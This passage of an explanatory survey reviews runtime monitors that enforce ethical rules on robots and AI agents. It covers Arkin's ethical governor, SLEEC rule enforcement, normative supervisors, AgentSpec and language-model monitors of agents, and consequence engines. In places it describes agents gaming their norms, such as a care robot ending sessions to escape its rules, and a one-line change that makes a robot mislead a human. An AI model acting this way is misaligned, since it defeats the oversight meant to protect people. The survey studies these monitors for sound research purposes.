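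This finding suggests that developers have had few ready-made runtime methods to adopt. De Sanctis and colleagues see the same gap in work on SLEEC rules, where researchers have built tools for writing rules, finding conflicts between them and verifying designs, but have done less to make the rules guide a working robot. The finding does not show that ethical checking is mostly retrospective. Requirements, design and most testing come before deployment, so a field that concentrates on these stages could neglect both live monitors and later audits.

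Calinescu and colleagues include runtime guardrails in their development process, but they still list adapting to new norms during operation as an open problem, because a user's social or cultural preferences may be unknown until the robot meets that person. De Sanctis and colleagues go further into live use with values@runtime, a framework that helps people notice when their decisions conflict with their own values and recommends alternatives. They demonstrated it with a shopping-basket tool. Because the framework advises people and leaves the decision to them, it avoids some of the risk of an enforcer.

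Live intervention is common outside ethics research. Automatic emergency braking, for example, compares the distance to an obstacle with how fast the car is approaching it. A car 8 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 10 metres per second will hit it in 0.8 seconds unless it slows or turns, which is too little time for a person to review the situation. Protecting life is an ethical aim, but the system can do it without interpreting anyone's wishes or weighing one value against another.

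Traffic law covers a wider set of norms. Jian and colleagues used a language model to turn legal provisions into driving requirements and built a compliance monitor for field tests. They call the monitor onboard and real-time in the abstract and introduction, but "offline" at the start of their results. Researchers are trying to bring legal checks into the vehicle, but this inconsistency makes the work weaker evidence that such checks already run in real time.

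Software agents provide stronger counter-evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes using monitors to block harmful actions as a core approach to overseeing agents. It reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, which reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. One example is CrabTrap, an open-source tool from Brex. According to the MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, CrabTrap uses a language model to check whether each network request an agent makes is legitimate, then passes the request on or blocks it.

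CrabTrap's task is broader than measuring a distance, because what counts as "legitimate" can depend on the agent's assignment and the circumstances. Language models can apply loosely worded instructions that older monitors could not, which weakens the claim that live checks are confined to narrow safety rules. It is less certain that they do so reliably. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effectiveness and limits.

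The claim that most ethical checks come after the event is plausible for judgments about fairness, autonomy or reasonable care, but much less convincing for collision avoidance or blocking unauthorised network requests.

### The calls for real-time monitoring

The idea of monitoring agents live predates the incidents of 2026. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposed it alongside agent identifiers and activity logs. The paper compared live monitoring to the way social media companies filter or flag abusive posts, and suggested it might be especially important for ensuring that users approve of what an agent does. An agent can take a consequential action without its user knowing, and the user then has no reason to complain or ask for an audit.

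Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that live checks are more valuable for agents because agents can cause harm directly, for instance by booking the wrong flight, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only if someone acts on it. Live checks are especially valuable when an action is hard to reverse. Mavračić's *Governing AI that actually listens* gives the example of a medical device deciding at 2 a.m. whether to give a patient insulin. An audit the next morning could explain a wrong dose, but the patient would already have received it.

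Medsker and Virmani argue that autonomous systems can act faster than people can intervene, which is a problem for laws that rely on a human overseer. How serious the problem is depends on the task. Someone watching a care robot might have four minutes to notice that it has not called for help, but nobody could approve thousands of network requests one by one. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and treat auditing after the event, real-time monitoring and steering as separate oversight practices.

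In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) wrote that major regulators and AI developers agreed by July 2026 that safe deployment required real-time monitoring. But they wrote that no mature infrastructure existed for the number and complexity of agents that companies were deploying. Banks and healthcare providers were already using agents in critical functions without the monitoring systems that regulators assumed they had.

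The October article in MIT Technology Review identifies some of the missing parts. As Le Fil IA summarises it, researchers examined the four most widely used software frameworks for agents and found no identifiers that stayed with an agent over time and no record of which people had approved which tasks. The article compares this to a bank that gives a thousand employees access to customer accounts but changes their badges every day.

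One proposal is to keep two kinds of log. The first would record what happened, including the agent's identity, human interventions and changes to the agent's permissions or memory. The second would record how the agent reached its decisions, including its reasoning and confidence. If an agent recommends refusing a mortgage and an adviser approves the refusal, the bank or its regulator should be able to identify both, during an audit or even as the decision is being made.

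The proposal complicates the contrast between acting early and investigating later, because both depend on telling agents apart. A company that cannot do this will struggle to stop the right agent, and an auditor will have the same trouble identifying the one responsible a month later. Better logs would help with both tasks, but a live monitor also needs a norm precise enough to apply before the borrower receives the refusal.

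## Runtime monitors that check written rules

The most direct way to make a norm precise enough for a live monitor is to write it as an explicit rule. The monitor then checks each situation or proposed action against that rule.

### The ethical governor

In 2009, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech described an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the governor is generally credited as the first working system for ethical reasoning in a machine.

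The governor is an enforcer placed between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It intercepts any command to use lethal force. It then turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and checks them against a list of prohibitions and a list of obligations. If any prohibition applies, it vetoes the attack. If none does, it still vetoes the attack unless an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, requires it.

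In one simulated test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. It had identified them correctly, and they were inside the zone where it could attack. But the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the strike and reported which rule had caused the veto.

In another test, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out an attack, and a mission rule required one, so the governor searched for a weapon and release point that would limit the damage. It found a way to bomb the convoy that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. Arkin's team had settled that trade-off in advance, in a table that matched each target's military importance to an acceptable level of collateral damage. They described the values as purely hypothetical. The test showed that the governor applied the table correctly,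 but not whether the values in it were right.

Both tests assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately. Similarly, Dennis and Fisher found that the other early systems they surveyed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or received it ready-made.

A veto works well for weapons because a robot can nearly always hold its fire, but a veto cannot make a care robot call for help. Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical reasoners sometimes need to propose actions as well as block them. A later version of the governor did this while monitoring conversations between caregivers and people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles and so are easily misread. When it detected cues such as raised voices, it responded with a spoken comment or a gesture.

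### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules can require actions as well as forbid them. Each rule has a default response, which may be followed by one or more defeaters. A defeater is a condition that sets aside the default response and may substitute another. A rule with two defeaters has this form:

If C0, then O0, unless C1, in which case O1, unless C2, in which case O2.

Each C is a condition and each O is an obligation. De Sanctis and colleagues, whose enforcement system is called SLEEC@run.time, evaluate the conditions in order:

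- If C0 is true and C1 is false, O0 applies.
- If C0 and C1 are true and C2 is false, O1 applies.
- If all three are true, O2 applies.

A defeater therefore counts only if every condition before it is also true. This matters in one rule for a humanoid robot that helps people with diabetes follow a strict diet and exercise programme at a rehabilitation centre. During a training session, if the patient is not exercising, the robot must show the next exercise after a one-minute rest. The rule has three defeaters. The first applies if the patient did too few repetitions, the second if the robot has already encouraged the patient, and the third if the exercises have caused a physical problem.

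The table applies the evaluation order to a patient who has stopped exercising.

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage the patient |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |
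| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage the patient |
| No | No | Yes | Show the next exercise after one minute |

The last two rows are troubling. A patient who stops early because of a painful knee is first encouraged to carry on, and one who finishes every repetition and then reports the same pain is given another exercise. Someone reading the rule as ordinary English would probably expect "unless the user has physical issues" to override everything before it.

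De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem and avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily. They also say that the robot's ordinary software, not its SLEEC rules, should handle severe physical problems. This leaves milder injuries uncovered, though exercise could make them worse. A separate rule for pain would cover them, but the engineers would then have to make sure that the robot never received simultaneous orders to suspend the session and to show the next exercise.

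### From a sensor reading to an action

Suppose a patient does eight of ten repetitions, stops, and stops again after some encouragement. SLEEC@run.time would handle this in five steps:

1. The robot's camera software counts the repetitions and detects that the patient is no longer moving. The monitor collects this information from the robot.
2. The monitor converts it into true-or-false conditions. "Exercising" and "physical problem" are false, while "too few repetitions" and "already encouraged" are true.
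3. The change in conditions prompts the enforcer to run one step of the rule model, a program that checks the conditions of all the rules together.
4. The model returns an obligation to ask the patient how to continue.
5. The executor translates that obligation into tasks and sends them to the robot's own control software, which puts them ahead of whatever it had planned. The robot then displays a question on its screen.

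The second step requires judgment. Another of the robot's rules depends on whether the room is "too warm", which the model defines as 26°C or above. A temperature threshold is fairly easy to choose, but the same set of rules also has a condition for a patient who is "particularly distressed", which is harder to define. Once the monitor has marked that condition true or false, the rule model cannot tell a clear case from a borderline one.

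The enforcer determines what the robot must do, and the robot's own software determines how to do it. This separation lets engineers add or remove rules without rewriting the rest of the system, even while the robot is running. It also makes the approach easier to transfer to other robots. *A process to enforce ethical requirements of autonomous systems at runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies the same process to firefighting drones.

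Engineers can also check the rule model for contradictions before they deploy it. For example, one built-in condition is that the robot must never have orders to open and close the door at the same time. This check can find conflicting rules but not missing ones.

### What the 750 test cases measured

The rehabilitation robot has nine SLEEC rules, covering exercise, meals, privacy and medical data. To review them, the researchers interviewed four academics who had all published on SLEEC methods. One expert proposed a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness, and others refined the rule about closing the door for privacy when the room is hot.

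The experts also disagreed about the purpose of a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy, while a third saw it as a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted the third expert's view. The robot would behave the same way in either case, but the disagreement shows that even specialists in writing these rules can differ about what a rule is for. The panel included no patients, nurses or doctors, who might have noticed other problems, such as the way the exercise rule handles pain.

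The researchers then generated 750 test cases by assigning random values to the conditions in the rules. For each case, they worked out which obligations the rules should produce and compared these with the system's output. All 750 matched, so the error rate for cases generated in the same way is probably below about 0.4%.

This is good evidence that the software executes its rules correctly, but little evidence about whether those rules are ethically adequate, because the expected answers came from the same rules. If a test case had a patient who had completed every repetition but was in pain, the expected answer would have been to show the next exercise, and the software would have passed by doing so. The tests also simulated the robot's perception, giving the software each condition as true or false, so they did not test whether it could recognise pain or distress.

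De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation. Their method assumes that the set of rules is complete, so it treats the robot's state as ethics-respectful whenever no rule is triggered. If a rule is missing, the monitor cannot distinguish a situation that raises no ethical concern from one that the rule writers overlooked.

The researchers also ran the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. The robot displayed exercises and asked the user how to continue, as the rule required. This shows that the software can control a physical robot, although the demonstration covered only one of the nine rules. The prototype could not yet handle time limits, so it could not have enforced the fall rule's four-minute limit.

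### Filtering a learning agent's choices

Some agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and comes to prefer those that earn rewards. These preferences are stored as numbers that are hard to inspect, and developers may have to retrain the agent from scratch when a norm changes. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a "normative supervisor" that keeps the norms outside the agent. At each step, the supervisor removes the actions that would break a norm, and the agent takes the remaining action it rates highest.

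The supervisor finds those actions with a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules. The prover's logic can handle rules with exceptions. A conclusion holds if some applicable rule supports it and every opposing rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger one.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with a car at a red light. One norm forbids the car to proceed, and another permits it to turn right if this is safe. The prover also needs definitions that a human driver would take for granted, such as "turning right counts as proceeding" and "moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe". Suppose the turn would take the car within 80 centimetres of a cyclist. The prohibition applies because turning right counts as proceeding, and the permission does not apply because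 the turn is unsafe, so the supervisor removes the turn from the car's options. If the road is clear, the permission overrides the prohibition and the turn remains available.

The two approaches handle exceptions differently. A SLEEC rule lists its exceptions in order, which makes it easier for a nurse or lawyer to read. The supervisor's logic can rank separate rules, which helps when rules written by different people conflict. It can also express duties that arise only after a breach. For instance, a robot that has missed the deadline for calling an ambulance might have to call at once and tell the family about the delay.

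When every available action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the set of norms it violates and recommends the one that violates the least. It also records each violation and its circumstances, so the log can support a later audit.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man, where players can earn points by eating ghosts. A "vegan" version forbade eating any ghost, and a "vegetarian" version allowed eating only one of them. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which tests another way of encoding the same norms, describes a set-up with 250 games for training and 1,000 for evaluation.

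Pac-Man can break the vegan rule even under supervision, because the ghosts move unpredictably and he may eat one that runs into him while he is standing still. The 2023 paper adds a norm against stopping where this could happen, but notes that Pac-Man may still eat a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues likewise used their records of violations to write further norms. The underlying problem is that their supervisor checks one action at a time, so a series of permitted moves can take the agent into a corner where it has no permitted moves left.

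Developers can instead build the norms into the agent's training. Neufeld used the same theorem prover to penalise violations while an agent was learning, so that it would learn to avoid them by itself. But this approach can lose one of the supervisor's main advantages, as a related method called the "normative restraining bolt" requires retraining whenever the norms change, according to AIhub. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns that an agent may also learn to game its norms, a problem called norm avoidance. For example, a care robot whose exercise rules apply only during training sessions might learn to end the session whenever a rule gets in its way. A monitor checking only those rules would report nothing, because the robot would have broken none of them.

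### Rules for language-model agents

Agents built on language models can write code, send money or control a robot in response to ordinary requests. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing rules that constrain such agents as they work. Each rule has three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning her son, but she also has a colleague called Bob. Any transfer could trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. AgentSpec checks rules before the agent acts, after it observes a result and when it finishes a task. A rule can also stop the agent, make it take a predefined action or prompt the language model to reconsider its plan.

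AgentSpec has no built-in way to express defeaters or deadlines. A developer could write exceptions as extra conditions and add a timer as a new trigger, but the language is better suited to stopping harmful actions than to detecting when an agent fails to take a required one.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains, first with rules written by people and then with rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model.

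| Domain | Rules written by people | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | Flagged 333 of 422 attempts | Caught 87.26% of risky code |
| Household robot tasks | Prevented every hazardous task; safe tasks completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26% | 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, as reported |
| Driving | Prevented violations in all 8 scenarios | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

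In the coding test, an agent received 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files or writing biased code. Wang and colleagues say that AgentSpec intercepted more than 90% of the risks, but their detailed results show that it intercepted 79% of the agent's attempts to run code. The difference seems to come from two categories in which AgentSpec flagged nothing. The researchers found that the agent's code in those categories lacked the flaw it had been told to include, so there was nothing to catch. Excluding those categories, the share is 91%.

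The researchers inspected the flagged code, judged 58 of the 333 cases harmless, and let them run. Someone using such a tool would have had to review all of those cases, and people who see many false alarms may start approving requests without reading them.

The household tests covered ten kinds of hazard, including fire, electric shock and broken objects. The agent completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without AgentSpec, and none with it. One rule stopped the robot from pouring water on a laptop by checking the target against a list of things it may water, such as houseplants. This approach is cautious, because the robot will also refuse to water anything missing from the list. Overall, the agent completed about 7% fewer safe tasks with the rules in place.

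Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmarks and adapted the driving rules from earlier work on the same scenarios. The near-perfect scores therefore measure how well the rules handle hazards someone has already described, not how many new hazards they would catch.

The researchers gave the rules written by o1 a harder test by evaluating the coding and household rules on cases the model had not seen. If the reported figures are right, the household rules rarely raised false alarms but missed 29% of the hazards.

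However, the paper also gives 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which would make it the recall. The arithmetic supports this. The researchers used 25 of the 250 risky cases as examples for o1, leaving 225 for the test, and 215 out of 225 is 95.56%. No whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%. The paper may well have swapped the labels for precision and recall. If so, the rules missed only about 4% of the hazards, but 29% of their alarms were false.

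The paper gives examples of both kinds of error. One rule did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another was meant to prevent dangerous pouring but banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. In code, o1 tended to protect only the files named in its examples, not similar ones.

Its driving rules failed in two scenarios involving traffic lights. In a third, o1 applied the speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane. Some of the successful rules were crude. To avoid collisions, one made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted the car's following and overtaking distances. More capable models may write better rules, but someone still has to check whether a rule that prevents one harm causes another.

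### Twenty driving systems on real roads

Jian and colleagues applied rule-checking to cars on real roads during a national autonomous-driving competition in China. They ran 20 driving systems from research institutions through 15 urban scenarios. The surrounding traffic was virtual, so a car could fail to yield to an ambulance without endangering anyone.

The monitor compared the movements of the car and the virtual traffic with driving requirements from Chinese traffic law. It found two main problems:

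- 85% of the systems, or 17 of the 20, made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. They crossed double yellow lines, changed lanes across solid white lines or straddled dashed lines for too long.
- More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic and pedestrians at marked crossings.

Jian and colleagues suggest that many driving systems treat other road users mainly as physical objects to avoid, without representing who has the right of way. A car may pass safely in front of a pedestrian and still break the law by failing to stop. A monitor that checked only for collisions would miss this violation.

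The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these rates do not describe everyday driving. Experts confirmed that the monitor's findings were accurate, which suggests it raised few or no false alarms, but the paper does not report how many violations the monitor missed. Virtual traffic also made the monitor's task easier, because the monitor received the other vehicles' movements directly and did not have to detect them with sensors.

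The field test used a real-time monitor onboard the car, although the paper mentions an "offline" monitor once. The monitor sat in the trunk and received live data on the movements of the car and the virtual traffic. The researchers also present the test as a step beyond offline verification.

The monitor flagged violations, but the paper describes no way for it to brake, steer or change the car's plan, so it was apparently a passive monitor rather than an enforcer. AgentSpec's driving rules did change how a car drove, but in only eight scenarios.

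Turning the traffic monitor into an enforcer would require a way to handle justified exceptions. Jian and colleagues point out that a car may be justified in breaking a traffic rule in an emergency, so an enforcer that never let it cross a solid line could cause a crash that a human driver would have avoided by swerving. A defeater could allow the car to cross if that were the only way to prevent a collision, but to apply it, the enforcer would have to predict what would happen if the car stayed in its lane.

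## Runtime monitors that predict consequences

To prevent harm that would result from inaction, a monitor has to predict what will happen if the robot does nothing and compare that with what would happen if it acted. Suppose a woman is walking towards a hole she hasn't noticed, and a robot is nearby. Standing still doesn't violate a rule that covers only the robot's present act, but she will fall in unless the robot gets in her way. Rule writers can cover an omission they have foreseen, as they did with the care robot's duty to call for help, but that duty begins only when someone is already on the floor, so it can't prevent the fall.

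A consequence engine makes this comparison by simulating the outcome of each available action before the robot chooses one. It repeats four steps:

1. List the actions the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each one, using models of the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby.
3. Score how dangerous the result would be for the robot and for each person.
4. Tell the robot's ordinary control software which action to take or avoid.

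*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) works through the example of the hole using danger scores from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human |

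If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot protects itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to her, which in this case is bumping into her at low speed. A written rule against touching people would have blocked the only action that saves her.

### The e-puck experiments

In 2014 the team tried this with e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One robot was the rescuer, and the others stood in for humans. The stand-ins drove straight towards a hole they could not detect, but they swerved to avoid obstacles, so the rescuer could save one by getting in its way. The hole existed only in software. The engine ran on a laptop linked by Wi-Fi, and a tracking system supplied every robot's position, so the experiment did not test the rescuer's perception or an onboard engine. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible moves, each 10 seconds ahead.

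Alone in the arena, the rescuer avoided the hole in every run. With one stand-in human, it made the rescue in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs. In the third trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole at the same time. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

The robot had enough time to save one of the stand-ins in those 14 runs. According to Winfield's (2014) blog post of the same name, the videos show that the robot set off towards one, detected the danger to the other almost immediately, turned, and lost the time it needed to reach either. The successes were largely luck, because small differences in starting time and position meant that the engine sometimes detected one danger well before the other.

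The engine started afresh every half second and kept no memory of its last choice. Each fresh start corrected earlier errors in predicting where the others would go, but it also meant that nothing committed the robot to finishing a rescue it had begun.

Winfield and his co-authors deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is a good reason not to program whom to save, but a weaker one for letting the robot keep changing course. Picking one at random and sticking with the choice requires no view about whose life matters more. A reader of the blog pointed out that the robots in one of Isaac Asimov's novels do this.

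Each turn the robot made was defensible on the scores at that moment, but the sequence as a whole was a failure. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) criticises consequence engines in general for judging single actions or short plans, and so overlooking small departures from a norm that add up. It proposes a filter that changes each planned action as little as possible, combined with a running total of departures called "mechanical guilt". The paper is mainly a mathematical framework, with illustrative results. The basic filter also judges one step at a time, unless engineers give it a longer planning horizon.

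### Fewer options on a humanoid robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the engine to Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. This version considered at most five moves instead of simulating a whole grid of them: going to either of two marked locations, or to one of three points along the other robot's predicted path. It estimated that path from the direction the other robot was looking, and discarded any interception point its own robot could not reach in time. Vanderelst and Winfield cite research suggesting that people, too, weigh only two or three alternatives at once.

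The engine scored the human's safety as 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is her predicted final distance from the danger in metres. The score is 0.92 at half a metre and 0.5 at 25 centimetres. If the safety score was 0.75 or lower (a distance of about 36 centimetres or less), nothing else counted towards that option's score. Above 0.75, the robot's own safety and whether it was obeying an order counted. Vanderelst and Winfield picked the shape of the curve arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

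Four experiments of five trials each used a second Nao as the human. The first robot kept away from a dangerous spot when it had no orders, and went there when ordered to. It intercepted the human when they were walking into danger, even if that meant postponing an order.

Sampling reduces computation, but the engine can only choose a rescue that is on its list. Dennis and Fisher point out that the Nao's ordinary controller supplied the options, so ethical considerations had already entered software that was supposed to be separate from the ethical layer. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later added a planner that produces further options when the ethical layer needs them, and an ethical black box that records how the layer reached each decision.

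To prevent needless switching, the Nao engine also imposed its best option only if that option beat the next best by at least 0.2. Even so, *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes the robot as "pathologically indecisive". In three of five trials in which two humans needed rescue at once, it set off towards one and then switched to the other.

### Proving that the engine follows its priorities

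Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a simplified version of the first engine. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

They proved that a person never fell into the hole if the robot had registered that the person was in danger and had a safe path to them. They could not prove that nobody would ever fall in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. One of the two humans was always safe, but the other fell in with a probability of 71.8%, mainly because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, close to its own goal. That figure results from the layout of the grid and is little evidence of how real robots would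 perform.

The researchers then tested the engine without any surroundings. They gave it four abstract actions and, for each, checked every combination of four possible mishaps: the human falling into the hole, the robot falling into the hole, the human colliding with something, and the robot colliding with something. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only when it predicted the same result for every other action.

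This proof covers the engine's choice of action but not the prediction behind it. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a woman will stop at the edge, the engine can follow its priorities perfectly and still let her fall. The robot also could not waver in the grid model, because it could reach any square in one step and so never had a half-finished rescue to abandon. The checked program was new, and closer to the simple selection rule than to the weighted scores that had steered the e-pucks. Bremner and colleagues narrowed the gap between the checked program and the robot's by having the checker read the robot's own decision rules.

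### One changed line

A robot that can predict which actions will help someone can use the same ability to predict which will hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with a guessing game between two Nao robots. One played a human who had to choose between two buttons, with a reward for the right choice and a penalty for the wrong one. The other, its assistant, had the correct answer. The assistant could do nothing, go to either button itself, or point to either one, and it assumed the human would follow its advice.

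The researchers changed only the line of code that turned predicted outcomes into a single score.

| Score used | Assistant's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The human's outcome | Pointed to the right button when the human was heading for the wrong one |
| The robot's own outcome | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human was doing |
| The human's outcome with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the right one |

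The third robot gained nothing from its behaviour. It used the same model of the human as the helpful version, and a better model would have made it more effective at causing harm.

Vanderelst and Winfield considered requiring a robot to verify its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers. They called for regulation and legislation, because people are responsible for a robot's conduct. They still supported building ethical robots, but warned that without such governance the work would increase the risk of misuse.

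The same weakness could cause harm by accident. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls the Nao's ethics "extremely fragile" because a typing error could reverse its priorities. Technical checks are more useful against such accidents than against deliberate changes. A stray minus sign would make a proof like the one by Dennis and colleagues fail if someone reran it after the change, but the proof would not stop an owner who had added the sign on purpose.

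### Predicting whether people will help

The early engines modelled people as objects that move in a straight line until something blocks them. This worked well enough for a robot moving through a corridor among five others that took no special notice of it, but it was less reliable when another robot was also making predictions. Winfield describes five runs in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on. In one, each predicted that the other would go straight, both turned into the same space, and they sidestepped back and forth like two pedestrians on a pavement.

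*FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, June 2026) models whether a person will agree to help during an evacuation. In its scenario, a rescue robot finds a fallen person and can either ask a nearby survivor to help or call one of a limited number of professional responders. The model draws on social identity theory, which holds that people tend to act on the values of a group when they feel part of it. Survivors who come to see themselves as a group are more likely to help a stranger. A predictor uses cues such as what people say and their demographic characteristics to estimate how likely a survivor is to help.

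FormIDEAble then builds a small model of the decision that includes the robot's options, the probabilities of people's responses, the time each step takes and its cost. A tool called UPPAAL Stratego searches for the best strategy, meaning a plan that specifies what to do in each situation that might arise. In symbols, it solves:

minimise E[cost], subject to P(reach G with cost ≤ B) ≥ p

G is the safety goal, such as help reaching the fallen person, B is a limit, such as the longest acceptable wait, and p is the required probability of success. The robot takes the first action in the strategy and can repeat the calculation if circumstances change, which takes up to a few seconds each time. An e-puck compared single moves using fixed predictions, whereas FormIDEAble can plan for a survivor who says no.

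Lestingi and colleagues tested it in 4,000 simulated evacuations. They compared it mainly with IDEA, an earlier system that also uses social identity but offers no safety guarantees. They varied the numbers of evacuees and responders widely in one set of runs, and used 800 evacuees and only nine responders in the other. The table gives the size of each difference.

| Compared with | Evacuation time, varied conditions | Evacuation time, few responders | Calls to responders, varied conditions | Calls to responders, few responders |
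|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | Small improvement | Large improvement | Not compared | Not compared |
| Always calling a responder | No significant difference | No significant difference | Negligible reduction | Medium reduction |
| Always asking a survivor | Negligible difference | Medium improvement | Not compared | Not compared |
| IDEA | Negligible difference | Small improvement | Negligible reduction | Medium reduction |

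FormIDEAble was therefore useful mainly when responders were scarce. In those runs, it cleared the building about as fast as a robot that always called a responder, but made fewer calls. Its predictions that help would arrive within the limit were correct at least 93% of the time.

These results come from simulated people. The researchers trained the identity predictor on 100 runs of the same simulator they used for the test, and they acknowledge that people in real emergencies may behave differently. The safety guarantee also holds only if the model's assumptions are correct.

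### What simulation can score

In another of the FormIDEAble tests, one survivor could help either of two victims, one of them a child. A strategy that minimised the time taken did not consistently improve the child's chances. When the researchers made rescuing the child an explicit goal, her chances rose substantially and the task took slightly longer. A person had to choose the priority, though the simulation could show the drawbacks of each option.

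This method suits collisions, falls, distances and waiting times because they are physical and can be simulated. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield gives this as a practical reason for building robots that judge actions by their results, since consequences can be estimated, while it is much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duty or virtue.

Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation is a poor way to detect threats to a person's free will or autonomy. A care robot might predict that a woman on the floor will get cold if nobody comes, but a model of her movements cannot show whether she would prefer to wait for her daughter. They think simulating how information spreads may be enough to judge privacy risks on social media, but probably not within a family or among a patient's carers, where much depends on who is told. FormIDEAble does not address this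 problem either, because it leaves norms beyond safety to future work. Since it uses demographic cues, the robot could also keep asking some groups for help and passing over others, an ethical problem that its own scores would miss.

In one of Winfield's experiments, the robot took account of a human's autonomy by calling out "danger!" If the human replied that it had understood, the robot reclassified the human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. Dennis and Fisher similarly suggest that a robot in a smoker's home should check that the person knows the risks and then leave them alone. They propose a separate source of evidence for each kind of value. A simulator would assess physical danger, other components would assess matters such as privacy, and a separate arbiter would weigh the evidence. They had not yet built this design when they described it in 2018.

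## What runtime checking costs in time and computing

Checking rules and simulating outcomes both take time, and an enforcer can prevent a lapse only if it finishes before the system acts. Sensors take a reading, software interprets it, and the monitor compares the situation with its norms. Some monitors also predict the outcome of each option. The system then has to carry out any correction. Published timings rarely cover all these steps, so a figure of a few milliseconds may describe only a small part of the total delay.

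### Where the time goes

De Sanctis and colleagues timed SLEEC@run.time, their enforcer for a rehabilitation robot, over 750 test cases. On average, the resulting instruction reached the robot 76.1 milliseconds after the simulated conditions changed. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds, about 2% of the total. The rest of the enforcer took another 42, probably because it had to update its stored information and pass requests between separate programs. Converting readings into conditions, translating obligations into tasks and sending messages, partly over Wi-Fi, took the remaining 32 or so. Most of the delay was software overhead, which engineers could reduce without changing the rules.

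The tests used a TurtleBot 4, which carries a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer. De Sanctis and colleagues call this a worst case because the robot has so little computing power. But the enforcement software ran on a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor, so the tests do not show that the robot could run it onboard. A lost network connection like the one in Rose's case would also cut the robot off from the enforcement software.

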